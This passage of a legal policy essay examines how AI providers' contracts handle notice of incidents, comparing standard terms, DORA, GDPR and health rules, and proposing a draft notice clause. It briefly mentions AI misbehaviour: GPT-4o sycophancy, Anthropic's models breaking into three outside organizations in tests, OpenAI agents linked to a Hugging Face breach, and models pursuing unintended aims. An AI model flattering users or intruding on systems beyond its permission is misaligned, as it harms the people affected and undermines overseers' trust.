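One objection to stronger protection is that it could weaken lawsuits, which help injured people discover what a company knew and, through the prospect of damages, give the company a reason to fix its products. A provider with a broad privilege could send every embarrassing test result to an exchange and then refuse to show it to a court. This objection is especially serious for AI because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside a provider.

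Supporters can reply that the law should protect the report but still hold the company liable for the fault. Congress did this for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs cannot use as evidence the reports the act requires or documents that a company created only to prepare them, but they can still obtain the company's ordinary records. These protections are untested because the rule that would start the reporting duty missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since October 1, 2026.

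Supporters also argue that plaintiffs lose nothing if nobody would have written the report without protection. This is convincing for a deployer's near misses, which employees often correct without writing anything down, but less so for a provider's test results, which its engineers need to record anyway.

A privilege for AI reports could therefore be narrow. It would cover the report and discussions about it inside the exchange, but leave test results, logs and customer complaints available to a court. The provider would also lose the privilege if it failed to warn affected deployers within a set time. Without this condition, a company could tell its competitors about a dangerous fault and claim the privilege without warning its own customers.

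Lawmakers would need to extend the privilege beyond cyber threats for it to cover a model that gives wrong doses. They could include any fault that might seriously injure someone, whether or not an attacker is involved. Faults such as missing minus signs would still fall outside the privilege. For those, providers mainly fear claims for refunds or damages under their contracts.

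## Contract terms on incident notice

A deployer's contract could require the provider to warn the deployer within a day of finding a fault, whether or not any law requires it. The standard terms that most deployers accept don't include this requirement.

### What the standard terms cover

A deployer usually accepts a main agreement on use, payment and liability, and a data-processing addendum on personal data. OpenAI (2025) updated its addendum in December 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The details of OpenAI's main agreement below come from the May 2025 version. A newer version replaced it in January 2026, and the extracts in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks the document, show the same liability cap and right to terminate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Data Processing Addendum* cover the same topics. The last two columns of the table describe Google's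 and Microsoft's general cloud terms, which also apply to the models they sell.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | Breaches of personal data it handles for the customer | Breaches of personal data the customer submits | Security breaches affecting any customer data | Security breaches affecting any customer data |
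| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 48 hours | Promptly | Promptly |
| Jailbreaks and misalignment findings | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Worse answers after a change | Notice if an update "materially reduces" functionality | No promise | Nothing specific to models | Nothing specific to models |
| Notice of model retirement | 6 months for general models | 60 days | Varies by model | 60 days in its 2025 policy, less in an emergency |
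| Quality of answers | "As is," but services must match their documentation | "As is" and "as available" | No promise of accuracy | Availability guarantee only |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Who may see confidential information | Staff, affiliates, contractors and agents who need it | Staff, agents and advisors who need it | Similar | Similar |
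| What the deployer must report | Unauthorized access | A compromised account or an attack | Unauthorized use | Account misuse and security incidents |

OpenAI's promise about updates is the closest of these to a duty to report faults. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI will email the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. The promise sets no deadline for the email and excludes beta features. OpenAI's lawyers probably wrote it for updates that remove features. An accounting firm with a similar contract could argue that Larkfield's new server software had reduced the model's functionality, but Larkfield could reply that the model still extracted tables, only less reliably.

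Even a firm that won this argument would recover little. If it pays $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000, and the standard terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. One fault can hit every customer at once, so without a cap, a provider whose 5,000 customers each lost $50,000 would owe $250 million. That is a good reason to limit damages, but it does not justify excusing the provider from emailing customers about the fault.

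Confidentiality terms can prevent a business from passing a provider's warning on to its customers. If a provider marked a jailbreak warning as confidential, the maker of a medical triage tool could show it to its own engineers but generally not to the hospitals that use the tool. Yet the hospitals might be the only ones able to take the necessary precautions.

A deployer that tries to check a warning also risks breaking its contract. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety mitigations, and its agreement makes no exception for customers testing their own products. A customer that breaks this rule can lose access and loses its protection against claims for indirect losses.

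Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms require deployers to report wrong answers. Both companies may use any feedback a customer sends, and neither has to reply.

### Breaches that the data terms may not cover

These notice duties can exclude even ordinary data breaches. Anthropic's 48-hour promise covers personal data that customers submit through its services. It may not have applied to the Cathedral intrusion, because the exposed contact and account details were probably part of Anthropic's own records rather than data customers had submitted.

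OpenAI's addendum is similarly limited to personal data that the company processes on a customer's behalf. The data stolen from Mixpanel described visitors to OpenAI's own website, so a customer could not easily have relied on the addendum to demand notice. OpenAI notified its customers anyway, and privacy law may have required it to.

The consequences of a late notice also depend on the type of incident. In its security measures for customers, OpenAI promises to report personal data breaches as the addendum requires. The main agreement lifts the ban on claims for indirect losses if OpenAI breaks its security measures, so a customer could arguably claim lost profits, up to the cap, for a late breach notice. The customer could not make the same argument about a late warning that the model was giving wrong answers.

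### What OpenAI requires from its own suppliers

OpenAI asks for much more notice when it is the customer. Under its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), a supplier must report an actual or suspected security incident within 48 hours. It must also promptly report any disruption, vulnerability or emerging threat that could compromise the integrity of its software or services. A supplier whose software had started dropping minus signs would arguably have to tell OpenAI, although OpenAI does not promise its own customers such notice. Suppliers must also give advance notice of any material infrastructure change that could affect the security of OpenAI's data.

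There are some good reasons for the difference. A supplier may have only a few large customers, and OpenAI depends on some suppliers to protect its most sensitive data. But the terms show that a large AI company considers early notice of suspected problems useful and practical.

Contract terms can restrict notice too tightly. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to report an incident to OpenAI within 24 hours and forbids them to tell customers or anyone else unless OpenAI directs it or the law requires it. This prevents contradictory messages, and OpenAI may know more than the subcontractor about who is at risk. But if OpenAI is slow, a customer could go unwarned even though the subcontractor already has the facts.

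### Stronger clauses in finance, health care and government

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 sets out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Article 30(2)(f) requires the supplier to help with any incident related to its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also set precise performance targets (Article 30(3)(a)) and require the supplier to give notice of any development that might materially affect its ability to meet them (Article 30(3)(b)).

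These two requirements could work well together for AI. Suppose a bank's contract with Larkfield allows wrong signs in at most 0.5% of long documents. An error rate of 4.2% would then be a development that Larkfield has to report, and nobody would have to decide whether it counts as a security incident. A bank that sets targets only for availability would not get this warning. DORA leaves the notice period to the parties, so the bank also has to negotiate one.

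Article 28 of the GDPR is narrower but better at passing duties from one company to the next. It requires processors to agree by contract to help controllers meet their security and breach duties. If a processor brings in another company, Article 28(4) requires that company's contract to contain the same data-protection obligations, and the first processor remains liable if the company fails to meet them. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses also list what a breach notice must contain and let the processor send the details in stages. An AI contract could copy all of these terms but define an incident more broadly than a personal data breach.

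US health law shows what can happen when a definition of "incident" is too wide. A hospital's contract with a supplier that handles patient records, called a business associate agreement, must require the supplier to report security incidents. Federal rules define these to include attempted intrusions, which happen all day. Many agreements therefore state that routine failed attempts occur and that the hospital has already received notice of them. An AI clause that covered every wrong answer would probably end up with similar wording. The health rules are also about patients' data, so they would cover a hijacked agent that reads medical records but normally not a wrong medicine dose.

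The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI come closest to covering faulty answers. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it and inform the buyer. Since the clauses cover accuracy and robustness, a rise in errors could trigger this duty even without a security breach. But public bodies don't have to use the clauses, which bind the supplier of the system rather than the company whose model it runs on. The clauses also leave liability to the rest of the contract.

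US federal buyers have made less progress on requiring notice of faults. An April 2025 White House memorandum encourages agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, which helps only with planned changes. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's purchasing contracts, proposed an AI clause with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The proposal appears to have focused on security and government data, and it is unclear whether the agency has adopted it.

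### Whether companies negotiate, follow and enforce the terms

Small customers seem to get the standard wording. An agreement between OpenAI and the software company WorkAdventure (OpenAI, 2025) has the same paragraph on new subcontractors as an earlier OpenAI agreement (OpenAI, 2024), which a German freedom-of-information site published. The earlier agreement promises notice at least 15 days before a new subcontractor starts handling personal data. The 2026 addendum sets no minimum notice period, although it gives customers 30 days to object instead of 15. Two agreements are a small sample, but they are consistent with a 2012 study of cloud contracts by Hon, Millard and Walden, which found that banks, governments and other large customers could negotiate while most others had to accept the provider's terms.

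Providers' contracts with governments differ from their public terms. Under OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers, material changes to its policies apply only if the customer agrees, which it can do by using a new service. Anthropic's federal terms change the advertising clause to fit a procurement rule. Some of these changes reflect general purchasing rules rather than bargaining over AI, but they show that providers can change their standard contracts when a large buyer needs them to.

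Notice of model retirement gives the best evidence on whether providers keep their promises, because providers publish the dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 11 announcements since September 2024, and every one gave at least the promised 60 days. The earliest five gave between 63 and 189 days, but the latest six, all since December 2025, gave between 60 and 62, so the minimum has become the normal period. A deployer that negotiates a deadline for incident notices should likewise expect most of them to arrive close to the deadline, and should not agree to a long one.

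After OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum in October about a shutdown "without required notice." By mid-November the thread had about 200 views and no replies.

Public evidence of enforcement is scarce, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration and bar class actions. Deployers with small losses can't combine their claims into one lawsuit, so each must decide whether arbitration is worthwhile when it can recover at most a year's fees. A customer can leave, as OpenAI did when it stopped using Mixpanel, but losing one small account has little effect on a provider.

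Regulators can enforce contract rules more effectively, though they find it easier to check whether a clause exists than whether it works. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle a case over giving patients' X-rays to a supplier without a business associate agreement. The settlement was about a missing contract, so it is not evidence that suppliers with such contracts report incidents promptly.

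### A draft clause

The following clause is meant for a contract between a provider and a deployer. The numbers in it are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Model incident.** A model incident is any of the following, if it could cause serious harm or significant loss through the Customer's product: (a) a jailbreak that works on a model the Customer uses; (b) an unintended rise in that model's errors on a type of task; (c) evidence that the model pursues aims or uses methods the Provider did not intend; or (d) unauthorized access to data about the Customer or its users, held by the Provider or its suppliers.
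2. **Trigger.** Time starts when the Provider confirms the incident, or when ten customers report substantially the same fault within seven days, whichever comes first. For unauthorized access, it starts on reasonable suspicion.
3. **Provisional notice.** Within 24 hours, the Provider will email the Customer's two named contacts. It will identify the affected versions and platforms as far as it can, recommend a precaution, and state what it does not yet know.
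4. **Full notice.** Within five business days, the Provider will supply the dates, the conditions, any measured failure rate, a workaround if there is one, and advice on past outputs.
5. **Updates.** The Provider will send an update at least weekly until the fix reaches every platform. It will send corrections to everyone who received the original notice.
6. **Permitted use.** The Customer may pass on whatever its own customers need to protect themselves. The Provider may withhold details that would mainly help an attacker.
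7. **Customer reports.** The Customer will report any repeated fault that could cause serious harm. The Provider will reply within five business days, stating whether it knows of the fault and can reproduce it.
8. **Good faith.** A notice or report is not an admission of fault. Neither party will penalize the other for sending one in good faith, or for careful testing of its own product to confirm an incident. This does not excuse the fault itself.
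9. **Intermediaries.** A company that resells access will forward each notice unchanged within 24 hours and include this clause in its own customers' contracts.
10. **Remedy.** For each day a notice is late, the Customer receives a credit for that day's fees for the affected model, and it may terminate without penalty. The liability cap does not apply to losses caused by deliberate concealment.

The definition includes a threshold of harm because of experience with health contracts. In doubtful cases, the provider should describe the fault and let the customer judge the harm. Part (d) covers data about the customer as well as data the customer submits, which closes the gap seen in the Cathedral and Mixpanel cases.

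The trigger based on customers' reports stops a provider from waiting indefinitely for its own tests. If the provider has not been able to reproduce the fault by then, it could send a provisional notice saying so, which would at least tell deployers that others were seeing the fault. The threshold of ten reports is a guess. A provider with a hundred customers would need a lower number, while a very large one might receive ten similar complaints every week without there being a real fault.

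The provisional notice has a short deadline because it doesn't have to contain much. The idea of naming two contacts comes from the US bank rule. The full notice has to give a failure rate only if the provider has measured one, since some providers would report unreliable figures if they had to give one within a week. Weekly updates give the provider a reason to finish the work after the initial embarrassment has passed.

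The permitted-use paragraph overrides the usual confidentiality terms, so a triage company could warn its hospitals. The paragraph on customers' reports gives deployers a right to an answer. OpenAI already accepts a two-way duty in a different business. Its *Ad Tools DPA* requires each party to tell the other about certain security incidents involving personal data.

The protection for good faith builds on Anthropic's data terms, under which a breach notice is not an admission of fault. But a contract binds only its parties, so an injured patient could still use the notice as evidence. The protection for testing keeps a deployer from losing its account for checking whether a known jailbreak works on its own chatbot.

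Intermediaries need duties of their own because a provider's notices often reach them but not their customers. Anthropic emails Claude API customers when it plans to retire a model, but advises businesses on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own schedules. An intermediary's customers can also get less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells access to models, gives its customers only 14 days' notice of a retirement. Microsoft's *Model retirements* allows an emergency retirement at shorter notice if a model has a security or compliance problem. This is sensible, but customers would find the notice more useful if Microsoft also had to explain the problem.

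The draft clause sets a mild remedy for late notice and a severe one for concealment, so that a provider that has missed the deadline still has a reason to send the notice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a contract imposed a flat $10,000 penalty for any late notice, and a provider that stayed silent had a 10% chance of being caught. A provider that had just missed the deadline would lose $10,000 by sending the notice and an expected $1,000 by saying nothing. Under the draft clause, the provider would owe a customer that pays $2,000 a month about $200 for a notice three days late. If concealment would cost that customer $50,000, which the provider would owe if caught, silence would cost the provider an expected $5,000. Deliberate concealment is difficult to prove, but a flat penalty clearly gives the wrong incentive.

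### How the clause would have worked in past incidents

The table shows how the draft clause would have applied to the five incidents with published dates if it had been in the affected businesses' contracts and, for the Mixpanel breach, also in Mixpanel's contract with OpenAI.

| Incident | What would have started the clock | First notice due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, 2026 | July 21 | Public statement on July 21 |
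| Anthropic's test intrusions | Anthropic found them by July 24, 2026 | July 25 | Public account on July 30 |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | OpenAI recognized the problem on April 27, 2025; complaints might have started the clock sooner | April 28 at the latest | Public statement on April 29 |
| Anthropic's infrastructure bugs | First repair by September 2, 2025; complaints might have started the clock in August | September 3 at the latest | Status-page notice on September 9 |
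| Mixpanel breach | Mixpanel learned of the stolen data on November 9, 2025 | November 10 to OpenAI, November 11 to its customers | Notice to customers from November 26 |

The current standard terms would probably not have required notice to customers in any of these cases, though the Mixpanel case is less certain. The draft clause would have helped most in that case, bringing the warning forward by about 15 days. It would have required OpenAI to send a provisional warning about fraudulent emails before it knew whose details the attacker had taken. OpenAI's existing 48-hour rule for suppliers might not have brought the warning forward, even if it was in Mixpanel's contract, because the long delay came after the first alert, in handing over the data.

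If the notice period had started when Anthropic confirmed the infrastructure bugs, customers would have heard about them at least six days sooner. Ten matching reports in mid-August could have brought the notice forward by about three weeks, but the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports might not have matched. Anthropic would also have had to keep sending updates until the repair reached Bedrock on September 18.

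The first notice in the Hugging Face case would have come no earlier than OpenAI's public statement. The full notice, however, would have been due on July 27, which was 30 days before OpenAI published figures on how much ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software reduced the behavior. OpenAI may not have had those figures in July, but it would have had to tell API customers what it did and didn't know about GPT-5.6 Sol. The clause would not have applied to the warning signs in May if they involved only models that customers could not buy.

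A notice clause would not have protected Hugging Face or the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into, because none of them was affected as a customer. A contract between a provider and its deployers is not suited to warning outsiders, which requires a legal duty or an arrangement such as SAFE.

### Deployers without bargaining power

A start-up that signs up with a credit card cannot negotiate this clause or rely on the current terms staying the same. Anthropic can change its terms 30 days after posting the new ones, or sooner if the law changes. It promises to email customers about updates, according to its page of legal documents. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it judges material, and other changes take effect when it posts them.

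Larger customers have some protection because, under OpenAI's main agreement, a signed order form takes priority over all other terms, and later updates generally do not affect order forms that both sides have already signed. Automated online orders do not get this protection. A deployer that negotiates a notice clause therefore has reason to put it in a signed order form. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also take priority over the main agreement, and OpenAI updated them as recently as November 13, 2026.

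Smaller deployers could benefit from clauses that others negotiate. DORA encourages financial firms and their suppliers to consider standard clauses written by public authorities. A banking regulator could write one for AI faults, and a small credit union could then ask for the same wording as a large bank. Trade associations could publish similar clauses for hospitals or accountants. To limit antitrust risk, the associations would need to keep the clauses voluntary and avoid organizing a joint refusal to buy.

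Public procurement may be a faster route. If several large governments bought only from providers that accepted a notice clause, those providers would have to build the monitoring, contact lists and procedures to comply. Sending the same notices to everyone else would then take little extra work. Providers might still reserve them for government customers, so a public buyer should ask providers to publish their notices or send them to all affected customers. That condition might raise the price somewhat, but one agency's purchase could protect thousands of businesses.

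Open-weight models are harder to cover because their licenses usually offer no warranty and impose no duty to report faults. A developer that gives a model away also has no fee to refund, and imposing the full clause on small developers could discourage them from releasing models. But a company that hosts an open model for paying customers could agree to watch for published faults and tell those customers about them, even if the original developer promises nothing. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers could buy the same service from a maintenance company.
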